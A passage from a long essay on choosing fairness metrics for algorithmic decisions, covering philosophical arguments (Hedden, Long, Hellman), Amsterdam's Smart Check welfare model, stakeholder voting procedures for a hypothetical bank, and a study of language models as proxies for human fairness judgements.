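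Independence is harder to achieve. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they read the same explanation. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have a trait, when it should be a share of those who don't have it. A survey that copied this definition would mislead all its participants in the same way.

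The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems describes the dilemma this creates. Judges are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all of them, such as the wording of a survey. But some wordings are misleading and may make each judge more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose three-quarters of wordings are clear, so that each person is right 60% of the time, and a quarter are misleading, so that each is right 40% of the time. The average is still 55%. But if 101 people all read the same randomly chosen wording, their majority is right only 74% of the time, and adding more people can't raise this above 75%. The 60 to 40 split now gives odds of about 3 to 1 that the majority is right, instead of 55 to 1. Repeating a survey with several differently worded explanations would therefore provide better evidence than adding participants to the original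 survey.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. A standard that a society already shares would be enough, so the answer doesn't have to be a moral fact independent of all human opinion. But if the vote itself makes a metric appropriate, there is no prior answer for agreement to be evidence of. The question also has to mean the same thing to everyone, which it didn't in Cheng and colleagues' interviews.

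### Hedden's coins

A single counterexample can refute a general claim, however many people believe it. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses one against the claim that an algorithm must satisfy certain metrics to be fair.

Each person in the example receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

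Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, there are 10 heads in each room of 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet the metrics differ:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads (demographic parity) | 60% | 50% |
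| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right (predictive parity) | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Room B has more errors because all its coins are close to 50%. Hedden finds it obvious that the algorithm treats nobody unfairly on account of their room, and concludes that none of these equalities is necessary for fairness. Two further criteria, which compare ratios of these quantities, also fail. Of the eleven criteria he considers, calibration within groups is the only one the example doesn't rule out. It requires that, in each group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For example,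 in each room, 60% of the people who score 0.6 should get heads.

Hedden acknowledges that rooms are very different from races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in Room A, and the room doesn't affect the coin. But he needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness doesn't require it. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria aren't necessary for every system but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used systems today. This is compatible with Hedden's conclusion, because showing that not all fair algorithms meet a criterion doesn't determine what a particular bank should do.

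Hedden's argument is also about predictions, while people may object to what an institution does with them. He gives the example of a congestion charge that is hard on poorer drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes instead of exempting them. Similarly, a government could address unfair effects of an accurate prediction through other policies or different cut-offs for different groups. He accepts that this may be impossible in practice, and that changing an algorithm that is fair in itself can then be right.

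In another version of the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone in Room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in Room B has one with a 30% chance. The algorithm can be calibrated within both rooms only if it uses people's rooms to predict. Hedden would be inclined to allow this. Yet leaving out group membership was one of the most popular ideas in Burda and van Otterloo's hiring survey, and counterfactual fairness did well in both credit studies. If Hedden is right, those results are evidence of what people prefer, but they don't make ignoring group membership a requirement of fairness.

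### Long and Hellman on error rates

Equal false positive rates were popular with Harrison and colleagues' participants, but Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that they do not measure fairness. One of his cases concerns two sections of a class with false positive rates of 10% and 40%. A grader can produce these rates while applying the same standard to both sections. Suppose a false positive is a student who deserves to pass but fails, and the grader wrongly fails half of the deserving students with borderline work and none of those with clearly good work. If 20 of 100 deserving students in one section have borderline work, and 80 of 100 in the other, the rates are 10% and 40%.

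A borderline student in the second section would have had the same chance of failing in the first. Long argues that people have no complaint about the group they are in if they would have no reason to prefer the other. The student can still complain about being wrongly failed, but not about being treated unfairly because of their section.

The same applies to the bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses a much larger share of the good payers in Group B, but it would refuse the same people whichever group they belonged to.

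This argument is less convincing for race than for sections of a class. A student can hand in the same essay in a different section, but a person's race may have affected their schooling, income and credit history. It is therefore unclear what it means to ask how the bank would treat the same applicant if they were of another race. If the comparison keeps the credit history fixed, it leaves out race's influence on that history, which many people consider unfair. Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. For instance, an unusually high rate might lead a bank to discover that it has poor information about one group.

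*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) gives error rates a larger role. Hellman argues that predictive parity mainly concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. A jury may be equally confident in a civil trial and a criminal trial that John punched Bill, yet find him liable in the civil trial and acquit him in the criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful finding of liability.

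One of her examples is an exam on which an A is supposed to show that a student is prepared:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, received an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, received a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, received an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, received a C | 14 | 57 |

An A is about equally reliable for both groups, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who receive one are prepared. But 91% of prepared women get an A, compared with 42% of prepared men.

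Hellman focuses on the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate because it can reflect how an institution weighs the two kinds of error. An airport would rather search many innocent travellers than miss one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather acquit several guilty people than convict one innocent person. A court that used a stricter standard of proof for white defendants than for Black defendants would be plainly unfair. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%), which looks like a similar difference in standards.

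Hellman treats the gap between the two groups' ratios as a reason to investigate whether the data are accurate and whether the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice. She doesn't conclude that COMPAS is unfair, because a single standard can produce different ratios if the evidence about the two groups differs. Suppose Black students leave school early more often because their schools were worse, and leaving early predicts reoffending. A court that relies on this prediction treats people worse because others treated them unfairly before, even if the prediction is accurate. Hedden's coin example can't refute this argument, because the people in it received their coins at random.

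The three philosophers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hedden also allows that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and none of the three thinks every fair system needs equal error rates. They differ more on how strongly a gap in error rates suggests unfairness, and on whether to judge only the predictions or also what an institution does with them.

### Philosophers disagree too

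If we should decide by argument which metrics are fair, arguments haven't yet led to a single answer. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even calibration as a requirement, arguing that we don't usually think a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes several other positions. Hu argues that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, but that only perfect predictions can be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Eva proposes that each group's average score should reflect its base rate. Hedden's algorithm meets this condition, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. The entry's objection to Eva's proposal is that fairness sometimes requires ignoring differences in risk, as when an airport screens everybody's bags.

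Other philosophers emphasise how an institution treats people. Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives across groups as initial evidence of unequal care. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we should be asking which metrics are fair, because an algorithm's statistics have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

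These arguments also depend on judgements about cases. Hedden expects readers to agree that his coin algorithm is fair, and Hellman expects them to agree that unequal standards of proof are unfair. Such judgements may be more reliable than an opinion about "equalized odds", because the cases are simple and the reader has nothing to gain. But a philosopher who relies on them can't dismiss everyone else's judgements as mere opinion.

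### Consultation and legitimacy

People who are subject to an algorithm may be entitled to a say in its rules, even if nobody can prove which metric is right. Similarly, people can accept a tax law as legitimate even if they voted against the party that passed it. On this view, the participants don't have to be good at finding the right answer. A bank, for example, has to impose some metric on people who disagree, and consulting them is a way to treat them as more than people it makes decisions about.

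Believing that experts know better may not justify excluding the public. The philosopher David Estlund, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, accepts that some people may be more competent than others. He still rejects rule by the competent, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and the people they exclude could rightly object.

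Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, places more weight on reasons than on votes. He argues that decision-makers owe the people they decide about a justification for an algorithm's outputs. He draws on the democratic ideal of public reason, which is roughly that rules binding everyone should rest on reasons that people with different moral and religious views could accept. A bank could tell a refused applicant that it chose equal opportunity because people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan. The bank would find it harder to defend the metric to that applicant only by saying that 55% of survey respondents liked it.

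Most studies in this field give little support to the claim that agreement makes a metric legitimate. Paid online workers who imagine a bail decision are usually not defendants themselves, and they don't know whether anyone will act on their answers. Even a vote that includes everybody can leave a small group permanently outnumbered. Defendants, for example, are a small share of any electorate, and most voters will never have a risk score.

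A legitimate procedure can also produce an unfair result. If applicants debate two metrics and then vote for one, the vote may give the bank good grounds for using that metric, but it doesn't show that the metric is fair. Applicants who voted against it can still say that it is unfair and try to change it.

### Weighing judgements against principles

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, used the term reflective equilibrium for a method that gives weight to both opinions and arguments. A person starts with considered judgements, which are those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal interest. They then look for principles that fit those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together.

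Suppose someone believes that false positive rates should always be equal. They then consider the class with rates of 10% and 40% and judge that the grader treated both sections fairly. They could give up the principle or limit it to groups that have suffered discrimination. If they limit it, they have to explain why history matters, perhaps with Hellman's argument about compounding injustice. That argument might also count against refusing parole to a prisoner because they were abused as a child, another of Hellman's examples. Anyone who uses the argument has to decide whether to accept this.

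On this approach, survey answers are a starting point. Interviews that raise objections and let people change their minds come closer to considered judgements than a single survey response does. Saha and colleagues found in their first survey that people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less, which suggests that some people would change their first answers on reflection.

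The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Richard Brandt criticised the method for relying on moral beliefs that may be no more than prejudice. Making prejudices consistent doesn't turn them into knowledge. A second criticism is that two people can reflect carefully and still end up with different principles. Defenders reply that any argument about fairness has to start from some judgement, and that a broad search for facts and rival theories can expose prejudices. This reply answers the first criticism better than the second, because people with different starting points may never converge.

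### What low agreement implies

Suppose the most popular metric in a survey gets only 35% of the vote. What follows depends on why agreement matters:

| Reason to care about agreement | What a low rate implies |
|---|---|
| It makes a metric appropriate | No single metric is appropriate for the whole population, though different groups might each have one |
| It is evidence of the right answer | The survey provides little evidence for any metric |
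| It doesn't matter, because argument decides | Nothing directly, though people's reasons may be worth examining |
| Consultation gives legitimacy | The procedure matters more, because more people will live under a metric they didn't choose |
| People's judgements have to fit their principles | People may need to reflect further, or may have reached different conclusions |

Only the first of these reasons could make low agreement an objection to a metric, and that objection would also apply to every less popular alternative.

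Condorcet's theorem shows that a majority can be reliable even when agreement is low. If 1,001 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but about 450 judges will disagree with it. Two judges picked at random would agree only 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. In this case, it would almost always be a mistake to conclude from the low agreement rate that the majority's metric was wrong.

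Low agreement on a yes-or-no question can't count against only one answer. If 50 of 100 people call a model fair and 50 call it unfair, both answers have the same support, so the 50% rate can't show that "fair" is wrong without also showing that "unfair" is wrong.

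## How stakeholder judgement can enter the choice for a deployed system

If a bank's applicants split evenly over whether a model is fair, the bank still has to decide whether to use it. Few developers ask the people their systems assess whether those systems are fair. In interviews, developers describe consulting mainly customers and users, and many have no fairness metric.

### What development teams do now

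Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They helped most of the teams plan a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group. Most teams had no standard measure of performance for their product, so they had to decide what counted as good performance before they could compare groups. A team that made text-prediction software usually counted how often people accepted the suggestions, but one of the team's managers objected that usage wasn't a measure of success.

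One team was building software to detect fraudulent money transfers. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted a strict model, while the business side didn't want it to flag almost every client. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team "gave in to the commercial point of view". The team's manager said the customer defines the best metric, and the customers were the companies that run the transfer platforms. People whose transfers the software might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

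Teams also had to decide which groups to check. According to Madaio's summary of the study, they considered how severe the harm might be, but also how easily they could collect data, how a failure would look in the press and which markets mattered most. Choosing groups by market favours those that already have money to spend.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Eleven used ordinary performance measures as a substitute for fairness metrics, and only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. Teams often put deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. The paper recommends that stakeholders agree on definitions early. It also illustrates the need for this, because it gives demographic parity and statistical parity as an example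 of two metrics that can rarely hold together, although they are two names for the same metric.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal model performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between them, so checking for equal performance doesn't avoid the choice of a metric. Experts and the public may also choose different metrics. Luo and colleagues note that AI experts often pick metrics that are easy to implement, such as demographic parity, but none of the study's 26 participants used demographic parity.

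### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam put far more effort into this than these teams did. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that might contain errors. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications that had problems. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for further checks, which could include a demand for bank statements or a home visit.

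The news organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (demographic parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (predictive parity) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
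| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears biased against Dutch applicants under predictive parity and biased in their favour under the other measures. City officials decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can do serious harm and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected predictive parity because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

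The city's measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. The figures imply that this share was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered its measure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, it would have met its criterion of sharing the burden equally between the groups. But a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

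In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens. The data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and two other outlets. In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project.

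According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. No fairness metric could have met the objections about democratic control and proportionality, because they concern whether to use such a model rather than how its errors are distributed across groups. The city removed age and some other variables and continued with the project.

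Tests in May 2022 showed that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. In response, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more to those whose cases hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in predictive parity grew, and the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often.

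Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling trade-offs between fairness metrics mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, even if it can't close them all.

The city ran a live pilot in spring and summer 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation instead of fewer. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

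The city's evaluation was more favourable. It reported that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. How easily a difference between the sexes could arise by chance depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, half of them women, a difference of 22% would arise by chance in almost one sample in five, compared with only about one in a hundred if it wrongly flagged 30%.

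In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain the model didn't discriminate. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Voting on food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let stakeholders shape the decision rule themselves, whereas stakeholders in Amsterdam commented on a model that officials had designed. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. A fifth of the recipient organisations had been getting 70% of the donations, partly because staff chose whatever was convenient.

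Twenty-three people took part at first, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations, and 15 completed every individual session. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation. The pairs varied in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Software then estimated a weight for each factor, so that a recipient's score for that participant was

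score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + … + w₈ × donation type.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule. They then compared it with the model the software had learned and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model, and five chose their own rule. One participant kept his own rule although it predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

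When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a recipient one point for each recipient ranked below it. A staff member sees the twelve recipients with the most points, along with each stakeholder group's average ranking, and makes the final decision.

After hearing participants' views on how much influence each group should have, Lee and colleagues gave the three staff members 46% of the votes. If the other 54% went to the 12 non-staff members who completed the sessions, each staff member counted for as much as three or four of them. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that they had no contact details for these people, and that food pantry staff represented their interests.

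All participants said the process made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. Staff discovered that they had been applying different criteria from one another. *WeBuildAI* also reports that the algorithm improved the distribution of donations. But the participants had chosen to take part and gave their opinions to the researchers who had built the system, so other people might be less impressed. One volunteer thought the result was fair but trusted the organisation less afterwards, because she had seen how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

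Nobody chooses a fairness metric in this approach. A bank could use it by asking people how much weight to give savings, income and missed payments, but the resulting rule might still approve far more people from one group than another. Someone would then have to decide whether that gap was acceptable.

### What the law settles first

Some choices are unlawful however many stakeholders support them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A bank has to examine gaps between the groups protected by the credit law whether or not stakeholders mention them. It may also examine gaps by other attributes, such as telephone registration, which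 bothered 15 of Luo and colleagues' participants.

Title VII also forbids some rules that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more often, unless the employer can show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The federal government has been moving away from it. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its main fair-lending rule. The plan to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule is part of the same shift. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII.

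US law also limits how an organisation may close a gap. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. With narrow exceptions, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, for example by setting a lower cut-off for one race.

European Union directives forbid direct discrimination. They also forbid indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. They set no numerical limit like four-fifths. They permit some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference for women in hiring. Data protection law also restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin, which developers need to measure a gap between groups.

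The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits as high-risk uses. Under strict conditions, it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. Its main duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

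These laws leave most of the choice between metrics open. But a bank should let people vote only on options that it may lawfully use. If Groups A and B in the loan example are racial groups, a US bank shouldn't offer a lower cut-off for Group B as an option.

### The bank's options and whom to ask

Suppose the bank hasn't yet put its model into use, and loan officers still make the decisions. Its engineers have built two alternatives to the original model, using different financial records. None of the three models uses an applicant's group. The figures are for 100 applicants from each group:

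| | Loan officers | Original model | Cautious model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to Groups A and B | 55 and 27 | 56 and 38 | 56 and 21 | 56 and 45 |
| Good payers refused | 15 and 12 | 12 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 3 |
| Loans that end in default | 10 and 9 | 8 and 14 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 18 |
| Criterion met | None of those below | Equalized odds | Predictive parity | Four-fifths rule |

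The bank first has to decide whom to ask. A survey of its borrowers would be easy, but it would leave out the 27 good payers whom the loan officers refused and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The bank could find some of them through debt advisers and community groups, though advisers may not want the same things as the people they advise.

There is a good case for giving more weight to those who have most to lose. An applicant who is wrongly refused can lose a home, while a loan officer loses little. But no neutral scale exists for comparing these stakes, and whoever sets the weights can determine the result. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that little research compares different stakeholders' views of the same system, since most studies look at a single group. The bank should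 at least publish each group's answers separately before it combines them.

### What to ask, and whether people understood

The bank could ask about metrics, consequences or individual cases. Engineers can use answers about metrics directly, but many people misunderstand the definitions. Questions about consequences are easier. To describe the choice between the original and cautious models, the bank could ask, "Would you refuse six more good payers in Group B to avoid 11 defaults?" But the bank decides which consequences to mention, and if it left out the refused good payers, the cautious model would look better than it is.

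Judging individual cases requires no statistics, but it can bring out different priorities. In the food donation project, one employee's written rule favoured poorer areas, while her choices between particular recipients favoured short journeys. She eventually kept the model based on her choices because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. The bank would miss such a conflict if it asked only one kind of question. It could ask about consequences first, then show people a few applicants whom the models treat differently and let them revise their answers.

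A short quiz can show whether people have understood the table. The bank might ask, "Under the cautious model, how many good payers in Group B don't get a loan?" (The answer is 12.) Excluding everyone who gets it wrong can remove far more of some groups than of others, as it did in the four-country survey, and could leave out the people with most at stake. It would be better to explain the table again, repeat the question, and report the results with and without those who still get it wrong.

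### How the voting rule can decide the winner

Suppose the bank gives out 100 votes, and everyone in a stakeholder group ranks the models in the same order:

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 40 | Cautious | Original | Wider |
| Group B applicants | 35 | Wider | Original | Cautious |
| Group A applicants | 25 | Original | Wider | Cautious |

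Three reasonable voting rules each produce a different winner. If the model with the most first choices wins, the bank adopts the cautious model. If the model with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their second choice, the wider model beats the cautious one by 60 to 40. Under the Borda rule, the original model wins with 125 points, compared with 95 for the wider model and 80 for the cautious one.

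How votes are allocated matters just as much. If staff had 20 votes and Group B applicants had 55, the wider model would win under all three rules.

The Borda rule rewards compromise, and its winner here, the original model, would also beat either rival in a direct vote. But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the engineers add a slightly worse copy of the wider model, and everybody ranks it just below the wider model. The wider model now wins with 195 points, ahead of the original with 190, the cautious model with 120 and the copy with 95. The bank therefore needs to fix both the list of options and the voting rule before it sees any rankings.

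Proportional voting rules protect minorities better when there are many things to choose. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes such a rule for public budgets. Citizens help set its parameters before it runs, and a minority can get some of the projects it wants. That protection is hard to reproduce when a bank needs a single lending model, because using the model a minority prefers for, say, 35% of applicants would mean treating similar people differently.

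A veto is another way to protect a minority. If Group B applicants could block any option that refused more than six of their good payers, they would rule out the cautious model and the loan officers. But if staff could also block any option with more than 20 defaults, they would rule out all the others, and no option would be left. A bank that grants vetoes has to say in advance what happens in a deadlock. Keeping the loan officers by default would favour whoever prefers them.

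### Weighing several objectives at once

Stakeholders don't have to support a single metric. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let them divide their support among eight metrics and accuracy. The eight come from three choices:

- Compare whole groups, or matched individuals from different groups.
- Accept differences in risk as legitimate, or treat them as a result of systemic injustice.
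- Look at everybody's predictions, or only at those for people who truly qualify.

Each metric is the disadvantaged group's average divided by the other group's, so a value of 1 means equality. Software then searches for a model that scores best on the weighted combination. Rahman and colleagues tried this on four datasets, including COMPAS and the German credit data.

A simplified version with two metrics shows how the weights work. The original model's ratios are 0.68 for approval rates and 1 for true positive rates. The wider model's are 45/56 = 0.80 and 90/80 = 1.125. If w is the weight on equal approval rates and the rest goes to equal opportunity, the total distance from equality is

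- original model: 0.321w
- wider model: 0.196w + 0.125(1 − w).

The totals are equal when w is 0.5, so anyone who gives more than half of their weight to approval rates should prefer the wider model, and anyone who gives less should prefer the original. The cautious model is further from equality than the original on both metrics, so it can be the best choice only if defaults also count.

Weights let people express a compromise, but averaging them can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 people choose a w of 0.3 and 40 choose 0.9. The average is 0.54, which selects the wider model, although 60 people prefer the original. Extreme weights also pull the average further than moderate ones, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. The bank could reduce both problems by using the median weight, here 0.3, or by asking people to vote on the models that different weights produce.

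### Setting a threshold

The bank also needs to know how large a gap people will accept. Luo and colleagues' participants could choose strict limits without giving anything up, but the bank could show people how many more defaults to expect under each limit. For example, replacing the original model with the wider one raises the ratio of approval rates to 0.80 but adds four defaults per 200 applicants. People who still want 0.80 after seeing this have given a more useful answer. However, the trade-off depends on the models the engineers happened to build, and a better one might offer the same ratio with fewer defaults.

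A strict threshold also requires enough data. Suppose the bank limits the gap in true positive rates to 5 percentage points and tests the original model on 100 new applicants from each group. The rates would be based on only about 60 good payers in Group A and 30 in Group B. Even if the underlying rates were equal, the model would fail the test by chance about half the time. To estimate the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 1,200 applicants from each group. It would also have to find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

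### Recording dissent and asking again

The bank should record the losing side's reasons along with the votes, because those reasons can turn out to be right. Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register shows how easily such reasons can be lost. The entry, last updated in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still presents the favourable bias tests from before the pilot as an advantage, but omits the pilot's results and the Participation Council's advice to stop, so readers can't learn from it why the project ended.

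A published record has drawbacks too. Applicants may speak less freely if the bank can identify them, and a detailed list of objections could help someone who wants to sue. The bank can publish reasons without names, and should be wary of using legal risk to justify secrecy.

The bank should also decide in advance when to reconsider its choice. Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fair in tests but then showed gaps in the opposite direction with real applicants, so approval based on test results shouldn't automatically extend to live use. The bank could consult people again after its first 1,200 decisions in each group, or whenever a gap exceeds the agreed threshold, the base rates change substantially, or the law changes. If it asked too often, fewer people would reply, and those who did might be the ones with the strongest views.

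### Language models as stand-ins

Consultation is slow, so a company might instead ask a language model what applicants would think. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce human judgements of fairness. They asked the models questions that 150 people had already answered. Each person had judged ten divisions of goods, such as a pirate's share of a treasure.

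The seven models in the main comparison matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time. The small model Phi-4-14B did best, and the most recent, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61%. No model could have reached 100%, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. But when Han and colleagues compared each model's most frequent answer with the most common human answer, they still matched only 60% to 82% of the time. Agreement was highest for very large or very small shares, where people also mostly agreed with each other. In less obvious cases, the models tended to apply stricter standards than people did.

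Further training on human answers didn't solve the problem. The models mainly learned to give the most common answer, so they matched the majority better but lost the range of opinion. That is a serious defect for a bank that wants to know how many applicants object to a model and why. The study concerns the division of goods. Models might do better or worse on questions about error rates, but it would take testing to show that they do better.

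The food donation project also used models to vote on people's behalf, but each was trained on one person's answers, and that person could inspect, reject or retrain it. A general language model has no such person to check it. The bank could reasonably use one to find confusing wording in a draft questionnaire, but it shouldn't count the model's answers as votes. Applicants would have good reason to object if the votes for the lending rule came from software.

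### Consultation as cover

An organisation can also consult real people after it has made its decision. The meetings then make the decision look shared, although nothing said in them could have changed it.

Amsterdam is a mixed case. The Participation Council's advice led the city to drop variables. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role and that the later decision to stop reflected the council's concerns. But the Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before that decision, and the city then tested the model on real applicants. According to Pulitzer Center, elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

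Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He may have been right, and people who reject every version of a model give its developers little help in choosing between versions. This is a reason to ask stakeholders separately whether to use a model at all and, if so, which one. An organisation that asks only which model they prefer can present a vote for the least bad option as support for the project.

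The Participation Council stopped taking part after six months. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. If half of the bank's invited applicants declined to rank the three models, the bank would need to find out whether they were busy or opposed to all three before announcing a winner.

Not using a model has consequences too. In the example, the loan officers refuse 27 good payers, while the original model refuses 18. The officers approve 75% of the good payers in Group A but 60% of those in Group B. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made a similar point about Amsterdam's return to caseworkers with their own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. She didn't think this was a reason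 to adopt the model.

To give people a real choice, the bank would have to include the loan officers as an option on the ballot, report the same measures for them as for the models, and say before the vote whether it will accept the result. It should also let people propose other options. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who urged Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The bank's applicants might prefer that the bank look for good payers in Group B who have never asked for a loan.
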